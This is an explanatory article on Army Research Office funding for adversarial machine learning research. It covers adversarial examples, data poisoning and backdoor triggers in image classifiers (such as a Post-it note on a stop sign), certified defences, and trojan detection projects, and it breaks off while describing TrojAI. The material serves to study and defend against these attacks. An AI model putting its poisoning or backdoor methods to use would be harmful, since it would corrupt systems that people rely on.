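# Army Research Office support for adversarial machine learning and AI robustness research

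## What the Army Research Office funds and what it says it wants

The Army Research Office (ARO) is the part of the United States Army that funds basic research by scientists outside the Army, most of them at universities. It belongs to the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), which also has its own scientists and facilities. Since at least 2017, ARO's interests have included adversarial machine learning, the study of how someone can deliberately make a trained model fail and how to prevent it. ARO also supports work on the broader subject of robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working in bad conditions, whether the cause is an enemy, a dirty lens or a street unlike any in the training data.

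In Army documents, a "contested environment" is one where an opponent is trying to deceive, jam or attack the Army's systems. A model used there has to withstand people who study it to defeat it, and ordinary accuracy tests do not measure that.

ARO publishes its interests in broad agency announcements, standing calls that list the research topics an agency will consider funding. Changes in the wording of these calls since 2012 show roughly when the Army became interested in attacks on machine learning.

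### Two halves of one laboratory

The Army Research Laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement for Foundational Research* (2022) covers November 2022 to November 2027. It replaced separate calls from ARO and the rest of the laboratory. The laboratory now has two parts, the Army Research Directorate and ARO. The Directorate does in-house research and funds outsiders mainly to advance that research, with applications often 10 to 20 years away. ARO funds research outside the Army, with applications often 20 to 30 years away. Most of ARO's awards are grants and cooperative agreements for basic research, though it may also fund some applied research.

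ARO is also strict about what counts as research. In the 2021 amendment to its earlier call, the *Broad Agency Announcement for Fundamental Research* (2017), it ruled out proposals that focus on specific devices or components.

On ARO's own timetable, a grant from 2018 might influence a working system around 2038 or 2048. A grant is therefore poor evidence that any Army system uses the resulting defence, or soon will.

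### From a topic to a grant

An applicant starts with the Army Research Laboratory's public list of topics. Each entry lists a technical contact, who for ARO is usually the programme manager overseeing that research. The laboratory strongly encourages applicants to talk to this person before writing anything. The applicant can then send an optional white paper, a short outline of the idea, and the contact says whether a full proposal is encouraged, based on the idea and the money available. Applicants can submit proposals at any time. Only a government contracting, grants or agreements officer can commit the money.

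ARL describes its topics as "suggestive, rather than limiting", so ARO can fund an idea that no topic mentions. It can also make no awards under a published topic. Because so much depends on an early conversation with the manager, the manager's judgement shapes the field in ways that are not publicly recorded.

| Award | Who can apply | Size and length |
|---|---|---|
| Single Investigator | An institution, on behalf of one researcher | No fixed sum; normally three years' support for the researcher and one or two graduate students or a postdoc |
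| Short-Term Innovative Research (STIR) | An institution with a new idea to test | Up to $60,000; nine months |
| Early Career Program | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents with fewer than five years in a tenure-track post | Up to $120,000 a year for three years |
| Presidential Early Career Award | By invitation, after an ARO manager's nomination | Up to $200,000 a year for up to five years |

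Single Investigator awards are the most common. ARO also pays for instruments, conferences and student internships, and it manages some grants under the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department programme for large university teams. Apart from the MURI grants, these awards are modest. An early-career award is at most $360,000, and STIR money cannot be spent on capital equipment, so the funded work will probably produce proofs, algorithms and experiments on small or medium-sized models.

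### Attacks and defences on a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a car uses a classifier *f* that takes a camera image *x* and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". Its makers trained it on thousands of labelled photographs of signs.

An attacker who cannot change the model can still alter the image. An adversarial example is an input with a change, often slight, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, for which *f*(*x* + δ) is no longer "stop". If the limit lets each pixel become only a few shades lighter or darker, a human driver would still recognise the sign at once. An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate whether to lighten or darken each pixel to lower the score for "stop", make a small change in that direction, and repeat.

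Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker slips altered or mislabelled photographs into the training set, and the makers then train a faulty classifier. The attacker doesn't need access to the car and may only need access to one of the places where the makers collect photographs.

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, or Trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. FedScoop's *Army looks to block data 'poisoning' in facial recognition, AI* describes a case in which New York University researchers trained a car's neural network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. A backdoor is hard to find because the classifier can behave normally on every sign without the note, so it would score well in a test on clean photographs.

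Certified robustness is a defence that mathematically guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. For the stop sign, it is a proof that *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every δ of size ε or less. Testing cannot provide this guarantee, because a tester can try only a finite number of attacks and an untried one may succeed. Similar guarantees exist against poisoning, where the limit is the number of training photographs the attacker may alter. A certificate covers only attacks within its limit, so one for faint changes across a whole image does not cover a sticker that hides a corner of the sign. A prediction can also be certified as stable when it is wrong.

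Most defences come without a proof, and the hard test for these is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Surviving only attacks that predate the defence is weak evidence that it works. For example, a system might blur every image before classifying it, which wipes out faint changes. An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation and look for a change that survives it.

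Models can also fail without an attacker. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, for example because there is snow on a sign, the camera is worn, or the country uses different signs. A classifier may misread only one snowy sign in a hundred, but an attacker who finds the conditions for that error may be able to reproduce them repeatedly. A low error rate under distribution shift therefore does not guarantee protection against attacks, and a proof about small pixel changes does not help with a sign that was missing from the training set.

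### What the Army has asked for since 2012

The Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for Basic and Applied Scientific Research* (2012), in force until March 2017, had a topic on information and software assurance. In the announcement's fourth amendment, the threats under that topic were those of conventional computer security, including Trojan circuits that a malicious insider might build into a chip and forged or manipulated social media data. ARO wanted better models of adversaries who attack networks, software and hardware. ARO did not ask for defences of machine-learning models under this topic.

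Five years later, in the original April text of its next call, the Army Research Office (2017) wrote that machine learning was still fragile when its surroundings changed, and asked for learning systems that could handle noise, observation errors and "potentially malicious input that aims to disrupt learning". The mention of malicious input was a clause in a paragraph about better AI, under intelligent systems. The information assurance topic in the same document, which had the same programme manager, Cliff Wang, covered wireless security, measures of system trustworthiness, deception of attackers and defences that keep changing a system's exposed surface. ARO's interest in attacks on learning therefore goes back at least to the spring of 2017, and in these topics it first appears outside the security programme.

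In September of that year, ARO held a workshop on adversarial machine learning. Tien Pham, a senior scientist on ARL's information sciences staff, presented the laboratory's research gaps there. *AI-enabled Real-time Situational Understanding at the Tactical Edge* (Pham, 2017) listed adversarial learning in a "contested, deceptive environment" alongside small samples, dirty data and heavy clutter. Other gaps included computing with very little power and time, learning over poor communications, and making AI explainable and predictable.

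Pham's slides then listed five planned research efforts. The first, on "adversarial distributed" machine learning, concerns a group of devices that learn together over an unreliable network while an enemy supplies some of the input. Pham asked researchers to explain the weaknesses that come from a model's own assumptions and to describe realistically where an attacker can reach a learning system, both in training and in use. He also wanted them to quantify the trade-off between an algorithm's complexity, its accuracy and its resistance to manipulation. Pham put changes between training and deployment in a separate effort on adaptive learning, so he separated them from enemy attacks more than ARO's calls did.

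The slides also argued that ARL should do this work. According to Pham, the literature dealt largely with benign adversarial settings, such as random noise, spam and phishing, and little work outside ARL's own cyber research alliance had modelled the inherent weaknesses of machine learning. This was a pitch for the laboratory's programme, and it understated what academics had done. FedScoop notes that a 2014 paper had already shown how easy it is to make images that mean nothing to people but that neural networks label with 99.99 per cent confidence. Pham made a stronger, narrower point that few researchers were studying learning under intermittent connections and tight limits on battlefield networks. Pham was presenting ARL's agenda to an ARO audience, so the list does not show what ARO went on to fund.

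In 2020 MaryAnne Fields, who ran ARO's intelligent systems programme, told FedScoop that countering backdoors and data poisoning was a high priority for her. She was discussing a $60,000 ARO grant to a Duke University team for software to find backdoors in face databases. Fields argued that the Army needs large databases, and that an opponent has room to insert bad data in them because nobody can check so much data by eye.

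Fields also described a fault that can arise without an attacker, which she called a "natural trigger". If every photograph labeled "Frank" shows a man in a hat, the model may call any man in a hat Frank, and may miss Frank when he is bareheaded. Fields saw a dilemma, because a larger database gives attackers more openings while a smaller one makes natural triggers more common. But her example suggests that variety matters more than size, since another thousand photographs of Frank in the same hat would not help, while a small collection showing him in many settings might.

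By the time ARO amended its call in 2021, its security programme had also taken up the subject. The information assurance topic now included a thrust called "Trusted Learning for Cyber Autonomy", which was not in the April 2017 text. It named data poisoning and fault injection (deliberately causing errors in a running system) as attacks that future autonomous systems would face while operating alongside soldiers. ARO complained that existing tests help to establish a system's integrity before deployment, but few techniques reduce the risk during a mission or repair a compromised system automatically. It wanted systems that can examine and update themselves in the field, and suggested "robustness certification or domain constraints" to make them more resilient. Domain constraints are facts about the subject that limit which inputs or answers make sense, such as the fact that a stop sign does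 not belong in the middle of a motorway.

ARO asked for models that can adapt and still be trusted, but these goals can conflict. If a model keeps learning during a mission, an enemy can poison it while nobody has time to inspect the data. A fixed model isn't open to that attack, but it cannot adjust to new surroundings. ARO left applicants to work out how far the two goals are compatible.

Fields's topic in the same 2021 document lists novelty, noise, observation errors and malicious input in one sentence as things learning systems should deal with. Proposals on snow-covered signs and on poisoned photographs could both fit that description, although a method for one may not help with the other. A project under this topic therefore need not involve attackers. The word "adversarial" is also an unreliable guide to a project's subject, since ARO's Knowledge Systems programme had a thrust on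 "adversarial reasoning" that concerned game theory and the behaviour of hostile groups.

The Army Research Laboratory's *Current Research Topics for the DEVCOM ARL BAA For Foundational Research* (2024) lists the topics as of 9 December 2024. (DEVCOM is the Army command above ARL, and BAA stands for broad agency announcement.) ARL can revise the list on its website without amending the announcement. Information assurance now had a different manager, Paul Yu, and a shorter description. "Trusted Learning for Cyber Autonomy" remained, with fault injection as its example of an attack, but data poisoning was no longer mentioned. Robustness certification also remained, but "domain adaptation" had replaced "domain constraints" next to it. Domain adaptation means adjusting a model to data unlike its training data, so a passage about resisting manipulation now included both a defence against attackers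 and a remedy for distribution shift.

Fields's topic still included a request about malicious input that disrupts learning, which describes poisoning without using the term, so the missing words do not show that ARO had lost interest in it. Yu's topic described the discovery of vulnerabilities in neural networks and other complex systems as an "enduring challenge", whereas the corresponding passage in 2021 had not mentioned neural networks.

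Two other ARO programmes on the December 2024 list requested work relevant to AI assurance. Knowledge Systems, under Robert St. Amant, repeated a 2021 request for the science behind AI safety, by which ARO meant rigorous specifications for combining components, monitoring while a system runs, and self-repair. Information Processing and Fusion, under John Hyatt, requested methods that record where data came from and identify which raw data lie behind a prediction. That wording, new since 2021, appeared in a passage about combining data from many sensors and did not mention attackers, but the same methods could help an investigator trace a misread stop sign back to the photographs that caused the error.

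## Mathematical guarantees from the early-career grants

ARO has used its Early Career Program to fund research on mathematical proofs that a model will withstand attack. Neil Gong at Duke University received an award for machine learning that is provably secure against adversarial examples and poisoning. Duke's Pratt School of Engineering announced it in *Gong Wins ARO Young Investigator Award to Secure Machine Learning* (21 April 2021). Soheil Feizi at the University of Maryland received another for his proposal "Provably Robust Dynamic Systems", about AI that acts over time, such as the software that steers a robot. The university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS) announced that award in *Feizi Receives Prestigious ARO Early Career Program Award* (19 July 2023). Each award is worth $360,000 over three years.

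Much of the mathematics is older than the grants. The main papers on which both projects build date from 2019 to 2021. The early-career grants did not fund these papers, but the papers help explain why ARO backed the two researchers.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier *f* into a new one with a certificate. To classify a photograph of a stop sign, the system makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An attacker's small change has little effect on the vote because the noise in each copy is much larger.

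Suppose *f* answers "stop" on a share pA of the noisy copies, and its second most common answer has a share pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change if the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The position is about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

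The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one value by 163 of its 255 levels, or a hundred values by 16 levels each. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, the same radius allows a change of less than half a level per value. Making the whole photograph one level lighter therefore falls outside this certificate, although no driver would notice the difference.

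The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed vote. With only two labels, that classifier separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker shifts the image by a distance d, its share of "stop" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. "Stop" keeps its majority until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is again 0.64 in the example. The argument doesn't depend on how *f* works inside, so it applies to neural networks of any size. It also shows that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two vote shares alone.

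Cohen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues, who called the method PixelDP, with the first proof for it, and Li and colleagues with a stronger one. Cohen and colleagues added the exact bound. They also cite a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Cao and Gong that proposed a similar technique as a practical defence, without a proof. Gong had therefore worked on the idea for years before the ARO award.

The Pratt School of Engineering described smoothing as adding noise to the training samples and having several algorithms vote, which mixes up two defences. Standard smoothing gets its guarantee by adding noise to copies of the image being classified and taking a vote among a single model's predictions for them. Researchers usually train that model on noisy images too, but only so that it can classify the noisy copies accurately. Voting among several models is a defence against poisoning. Some poisoning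 defences also add noise to the training data, which may explain the confusion. Gong also told the school that the project aimed to guarantee "correct predictions", but a certificate guarantees only that a prediction will stay the same.

The noise that masks an attack also obscures part of the image, which makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was certifiably right on 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, and right on 67 per cent with no attack. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent. The method also takes extra computation, because nobody can calculate a neural network's exact vote shares and the system has to estimate them by classifying many noisy copies of each image. Because the shares are estimates, the certificate can be wrong, with a small probability chosen in advance.

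Gong's group built on this work during the award. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) extended smoothing to images with several correct labels, guaranteeing that a certain number of them will stay in the answer. In one setting on the VOC 2007 benchmark, at a radius of 0.5, it guaranteed 66.4 per cent of the true labels, against 51.6 per cent for an adapted older method. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed the chance of a wrong certificate when classifying point clouds, three-dimensional scans of the kind that self-driving cars use. Its guarantee always holds if the attacker adds, deletes or modifies fewer than a certain number of points. The dates alone do not show that ARO paid for either paper.

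### When the attacker can watch and respond

Feizi's project starts from a gap in this proof. The proof assumes that the attacker alters an image without knowing what the noise will be. But a robot takes in one image after another, so an attacker can watch how it reacts to one before altering the next. Those reactions depend partly on the earlier noise, so the next alteration does too. The proof requires the noisy inputs to form the original bell curve moved to one side, and they no longer do. UMIACS said that methods for static models fall short because attackers can adapt in this way.

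Researchers had tried to certify every action separately. But this approach loses the guarantee for the whole run if the attacker can change even one action, including one that doesn't matter. In the video game Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way is usually harmless while the ball is travelling away.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certified the total score instead. Their agent adds noise to each observation before choosing an action, and some of its actions may change under attack. The attacker has a budget B for the whole run and can save it for the moments that matter. If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks, its probability under attack is at least

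Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that wins 90 per cent of its rounds would still win at least 78 per cent against an attacker with a budget of half of σ, and at least 61 per cent against one with a budget equal to σ. These bounds come from the same expression as in the proof for single images. Kumar and colleagues showed that, in the worst possible game, an attacker who watches and adapts can do no more damage than one who uses the whole budget on the first observation.

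They tested the method on Pong, another Atari game and two simple control tasks. In Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the guaranteed score was higher than an undefended agent's actual score under attack. The smoothed agents scored much higher under attack than their guaranteed minimum, and the researchers could not tell whether that minimum was too low or their attack too weak.

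The Pong result was for a single round of about 100 steps. Kumar and colleagues report that for a full game, the certificates "unfortunately do not scale with the length of the game". That is a serious limit for a robot on a mission of several hours, because one budget has to cover everything it sees. The attack model is also narrow, since it covers corrupted observations but not an opponent who blocks the road or behaves deceptively in front of the camera. UMIACS wrote that Feizi expected systems able to function in "unexpected or changing environments", which a proof about small alterations does not provide.

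Policy smoothing came two years before ARO's award to Feizi, so it is better evidence of the project's starting point than of its results. Feizi has since begun working on language models. The University of Maryland's *Feizi Receives $1M Award to Advance the Foundations of Reasoning AI Models* reports a presidential early-career award of $200,000 a year for five years, for work on AI reasoning and on attacks against such models. The amount matches the maximum in ARO's terms, but other agencies also nominate people for these awards, so the nomination may not have come from ARO.

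### Votes that survive poisoned data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against attackers who corrupt the training photographs, a threat that adding noise to the camera image does not address. It divides the training set into separate groups, trains one model on each group and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each photograph to a group using only its own contents, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing a photograph therefore affects only one group and changes at most one vote.

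Suppose 50 models classify a stop sign, with 35 voting "stop" and 15 voting "speed limit". If an attacker corrupts nine of the majority's models, the count becomes 26 to 24 and "stop" still wins. Corrupting a tenth would tie the vote, and "stop" would lose if ties go to the attacker. Tolerating nine corrupted models means tolerating nine added photographs but only four altered ones, because altering a photograph amounts to removing one and adding another, which can affect two groups.

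Levine and Feizi tested this on a German collection of 39,209 training images of traffic signs in 43 classes. With 50 models, accuracy without an attack was 89.2 per cent, and at least half of the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly after any 20 additions to or deletions from the training set. Twenty images are only about 0.05 per cent of that set. With 100 models, accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent and the guarantee for half the test images shrank to four changes, because each model had too few photographs to learn from. More models should otherwise allow a larger guarantee, since an attacker needs to corrupt nearly half of them to overturn a unanimous vote.

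*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) used random samples instead of separate groups. In bagging, an older technique, each model trains on a different random draw from the full training set. An altered image can end up in several samples, but if the samples are small, most of them will not contain it. The paper's classifier for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, had a certified accuracy of 91.1 per cent with 100 training images altered, deleted or added. It combined 1,000 models trained on 100 images each, so about 85 per cent of the models would have trained on no altered images.

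The calculation is simple if the vote shares are known exactly. Suppose 90 per cent of the models vote for the right digit and 10 per cent for another. In the worst case, every model trained on an altered image switches from the right digit to the other one. The right digit still wins if fewer than 40 per cent of the models were trained on an altered image. When each model is trained on a sample of 100 images from a set of 60,000, this holds for up to 305 altered images.

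In practice the vote shares are estimates, so the bagging guarantee carries a small probability of error, which Jia and colleagues set at 0.1 per cent for the whole test set. Levine and Feizi's guarantee has no such error, but it requires a training procedure that gives exactly the same model every time, whereas bagging works with any procedure. The two headline numbers are hard to compare directly because Jia and colleagues count an altered image as one change and Levine and Feizi count it as two. Both papers are from 2020, before the ARO awards, and neither lists an Army grant as a source of funding.

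The same idea also works when the attacker controls whole devices. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), from Gong's group, applied it to federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data. The method divides the devices into groups, trains a model for each group and takes a vote. With 1,000 devices, 100 of them malicious, and 500 groups, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81 per cent. The method is close to the distributed learning Pham had asked for in 2017, but its guarantee assumes a limit on the number of malicious devices, and an attacker may be able to simulate many fake ones. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave recommender systems a similar guarantee against fake users: at least a certain number of the original recommendations will remain.

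Feizi's group later made better use of the votes. In a simple majority vote, a model that votes for a third label doesn't affect the margin between the top two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which each model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scored higher. This tends to widen the winner's lead. It also gives the attacker new options, such as pushing the winner out in the first round or promoting a weaker rival into the second, so the certificate has to cover whichever option requires the fewest changes to the training data.

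The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to about three to five percentage points on digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It also saved computing time, and against larger attacks it sometimes beat Finite Aggregation, a rival method with overlapping groups, with a thirty-second of the training. Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but for a version that trains several models on each group. The run-off itself accounts for less than four of those points. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly because models with little information about an image now help decide its label. The paper lists an Army grant among several sources of funding, but the group wrote it before Maryland announced Feizi's ARO award.

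Certificates against a few dozen bad photographs may be too weak to matter when an attacker can upload thousands. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting among separately trained models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. The certificates would then be weak mostly because of how much data the models need. But the conjecture is unproved, and a constant factor can still be large in practice.

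To offset the loss of accuracy, Jia and colleagues started from a network already trained on other images, which considerably raised certified accuracy on small colour photographs. They assumed that nobody had poisoned that network, so the defence then depends on data that its guarantee doesn't cover. Levine and Feizi's 50 traffic-sign models each took under three minutes to train on one graphics processor, because each used only a fiftieth of the data. Bagging with thousands of models takes much more computation.

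### Backdoors and the work of 2025 and 2026

Voting also gives some protection against backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the trigger must not fool the system when the training data are clean. The system classifies a stop sign with a yellow note on it like any other image, so if models trained on clean data would recognise the sign by a wide margin of votes, a few poisoned photographs cannot change the result.

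That approach allows the attacker to alter a training image in any way. Many backdoor attacks rely on faint changes that a person checking the data would miss, and a defence can exploit this limit. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random samples with random noise. It describes an attacker by four limits: how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each image can change, how far each label can change, and how large the trigger on the test image can be. The defence draws a random sample of the training set, adds noise to the images and, if useful, to the labels, trains a model and classifies a noisy copy of the test image. It repeats this many times and takes a vote among the classifications.

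The difficulty is in the proof. A sample of 100 from 60,000 images has 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and earlier methods needed a new derivation for each mixture of noise and attack. Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the randomised clean data and the randomised poisoned data are close enough, no model can react to them differently enough to overturn the vote. They group the samples by s, the number of altered images in each. For one such measure, with *k* images per sample and *m* of *n* training images altered by at most ε each, the distance is at most

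Σ P(s) × [2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1],

where P(s) is the chance that a sample of *k* contains *s* altered images.

With the MNIST numbers above, about 15 per cent of samples contain at least one of the 100 altered images, and the analysis of plain bagging counts every model trained on those samples as corrupted. If the attacker can change each image by a distance of at most σ, the formula limits the change in any label's vote share to about 6 per cent. If the attack also places a trigger on the test image, the formula has another term under the square root.

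In tests on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, the combined method kept over 45 per cent certified accuracy against backdoors when 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The certified accuracy of an earlier method, which adds noise to the full training set, fell to zero beyond 0.5 per cent poisoning. The improvement is impressive, but the accuracy is still low, because a program that always answers "1" would be right about half the time regardless of poisoning.

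The advantage also disappears quickly as the attacker's changes grow. On MNIST, allowing changes of size 2 instead of 1 left the certificate almost no better than plain bagging. Adding noise to the labels helped only when there were two classes. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digit experiments, and they list the amount of training as a limitation, along with their poor understanding of when to discard data and when to add noise. Their Army support came through an ARL cooperative agreement, and they also had other funders.

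Other researchers have recently tried to avoid training so many models. According to Rose and Oprea, Sosnin and colleagues (2025) certify the training process itself by extending a software verification technique that tracks every value a program could reach. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026) certify networks that learn from graphs, such as social networks, using a mathematical approximation of how a neural network trains. These methods depend on the type of model or training, whereas the voting defences can use almost any classifier.

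## Experiments on hidden triggers and robust learning

The voting defences help only people who control the training. A buyer of a finished model cannot split its training photographs into groups and retrain it, and has to inspect the model as it is. ARO has supported two projects on this kind of inspection, a small one at Duke and a large programme called TrojAI, which it supported jointly with an intelligence agency. It also managed a $6 million MURI grant to the University of Pennsylvania for wider work on robust learning. All three relied mainly on experiments, so it matters who chose the attacks and who judged the results.

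### A trigger among 1,284 faces

The STIR grant that Fields discussed with FedScoop funded the Duke project, which Helen Li and Yiran Chen led. Two members of their laboratory, Yukun Yang and Ximing Qiao, entered the defence category of a 2019 competition called HackML. According to Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), each team received ten photographs of each of 1,284 people and had to find a trigger hidden in the photographs of a few of those people.

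Qiao described three unknowns: whose photographs contain the trigger, where it is in the picture, and what it looks like. The Duke software scanned all 1,284 classes and flagged those with an unusually strong response, then located the suspicious region, then reconstructed the trigger's likely shape and colour. In one example it produced two connected ovals in front of the eyes, which the team matched to a pair of sunglasses in the original photographs.

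The Duke team won first prize. Neither Duke's announcement nor the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Software detects backdoor attacks on facial recognition* (2020) gives a detection rate or false-alarm count, so the prize is evidence of little more than that Duke beat the other entrants on one dataset. The contest also stopped once a team had found the trigger. Qiao expected that retraining the model to ignore the trigger would be a simple next step.

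*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019), a paper from the same group, suggests that this step can go wrong. Qiao, Yang and Li planted a three-by-three-pixel trigger in a model, then tried to reconstruct it with an existing method that adjusts pixels until the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. They ran the method several times, and it found a different pattern each time. The model had learned to respond to a family of patterns, many of which worked better than the attacker's original. A model with a checkerboard trigger, for instance, also responded to the checkerboard with black and white swapped. Retraining against one of these patterns may leave the original trigger working.

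The MESA method tries to learn the whole family of triggers by training several small networks to generate them. Each network has its own minimum for how strongly a trigger must push the model towards the attacker's answer. Each is also rewarded for variety, because otherwise it would produce only a handful of patterns. The defender then adds newly generated triggers to a few clean images and retrains the model on these images with their correct labels.

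Qiao and colleagues tested the MESA defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using triggers made of nine black or white pixels. Nine such pixels can form 512 patterns, and the researchers tested all 51 that remain after leaving out rotations, reflections and colour-swapped copies. The triggers worked on 92.3 to 99.8 per cent of images before the defence and 1.2 to 5.9 per cent after it. With the older method, retraining against a single reconstructed pattern, they still worked on anywhere from 2.4 to 51.4 per cent. MESA's average of 3.4 per cent was close to the 2.4 per cent achieved by retraining with the attacker's actual trigger.

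These are good results under easy conditions. The defender knew the trigger's size and had 8,000 clean images, and the trigger covered less than one per cent of the picture. A defender looking for a trigger such as a hat or a pair of glasses would not know its size in advance. Qiao and colleagues also chose the attacks and tested the defence themselves. The preprint lists no funder, so it is related work by the grant's researchers, not a documented product of the grant.

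### Dust on the lens and stickers on the sign

The Pennsylvania project was larger. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Engineering receives $6 million Department of Defense grant for AI research* names computer scientist Insup Lee as its leader and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia as a partner. The hospital took part because the project drew on how children learn.

Lee directs Penn's PRECISE Center. The "adversarial" inputs in the center's project *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks* include image tampering, dust on a camera lens and the change from day to night. Some of the project's results therefore have less to do with attackers than its title suggests.

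The work had three parts. One aimed to teach models concepts such as shapes and relationships, which are less affected by noise than surface texture is. Another dealt with models that adapt to changing surroundings, and the third with verifying and monitoring models in use. The University of Pennsylvania's *Project Overview & Accomplishments* describes the project as concluded and lists dozens of results, including a system called SuperStAR that "recovered 14.21% accuracy" on corrupted images.

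SuperStAR deals only with distribution shift. Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DC4L*, designed it to clean up images before they are classified. It measures the average brightness, contrast and complexity of a batch of images and picks a correction from a library of standard image-processing steps. It then measures again and may pick another. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the corrected batch as a whole looked more like clean images and a lower one when a correction altered the images too much. SuperStAR stops when further changes bring little benefit, and it leaves the batch alone if a separate check predicts that corrections won't help.

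The researchers tested SuperStAR on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 19 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs. The 14.21-point gain was its best result. It came on images with shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, where the accuracy of a classifier with ordinary training rose from 28.6 to 42.8 per cent. A classifier whose training had already included heavily altered images gained only 6.6 points, but with SuperStAR it was the most accurate on this noise, at 62.4 per cent. On snow, SuperStAR made every classifier slightly worse. The Penn summary also gives the 14.21 figure for a second benchmark, CIFAR-100-C, but the best gain there was 8.25 points, and in one case accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

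Lin and colleagues acknowledge an ARO grant. Their method assumes that a natural disturbance, such as snow, lasts from one frame to the next, so the system has time to respond. An attacker can change tactics between frames, and the researchers do not test that case.

VisionGuard, another system on Penn's list, is designed to detect attacks. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*. It relies on the observation that small changes to an adversarial image often alter how it is classified. VisionGuard classifies each image twice, once as it arrived and once after a change that should not affect the answer, such as extra brightness. A clean stop sign usually gets similar scores both times. If the scores differ by more than a set threshold, VisionGuard raises an alarm.

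In *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) extended the detector to video by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They put black and white stickers on real traffic signs, in positions calculated to fool a classifier, and filmed the signs with a phone while approaching from about 15 metres. The classifier read attacked stop signs correctly in only 1.6 per cent of frames. The table gives the percentage of frames the detector correctly labelled as attacked or clean.

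| Sign | Attacked, one frame | Attacked, all frames so far | Clean, one frame | Clean, all frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 97.3 | 99.8 | 87.4 | 93.0 |
| Speed limit 35 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 85.4 | 98.6 |
| Yield | 86.3 | 83.3 | 92.6 | 100 |

Voting helped in every case but one. The paper includes a proof that it must help if the detector is right with probability p on each frame, p is above one half, its errors on different frames are independent, and the number of frames is more than

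2 ln(2/(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)².

That comes to 10 frames for a detector right 90 per cent of the time and 81 for one right 60 per cent of the time. (The paper's worked examples give half these numbers, which does not match its formula.) But frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same picture, so a detector fooled by one is likely to be fooled by the next. Voting also makes a poor detector worse. A rival method designed for faint digital noise recognised 34 per cent of single frames of attacked speed limit signs, but only 11.2 per cent when it voted over all the frames so far.

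ARO's contribution to VisionGuard is uncertain. The first version of *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* dates from February 2020, before the MURI grant was announced, and credits the defence research agency DARPA instead of ARO.

### TrojAI's sealed test

In both university projects, researchers mostly evaluated their own work. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) called for independent testing. ARO issued it with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The funded teams would write software that takes in a neural network and reports the probability that it contains a Trojan. A separate team would run that software on its own machines, against models its developers had never seen.

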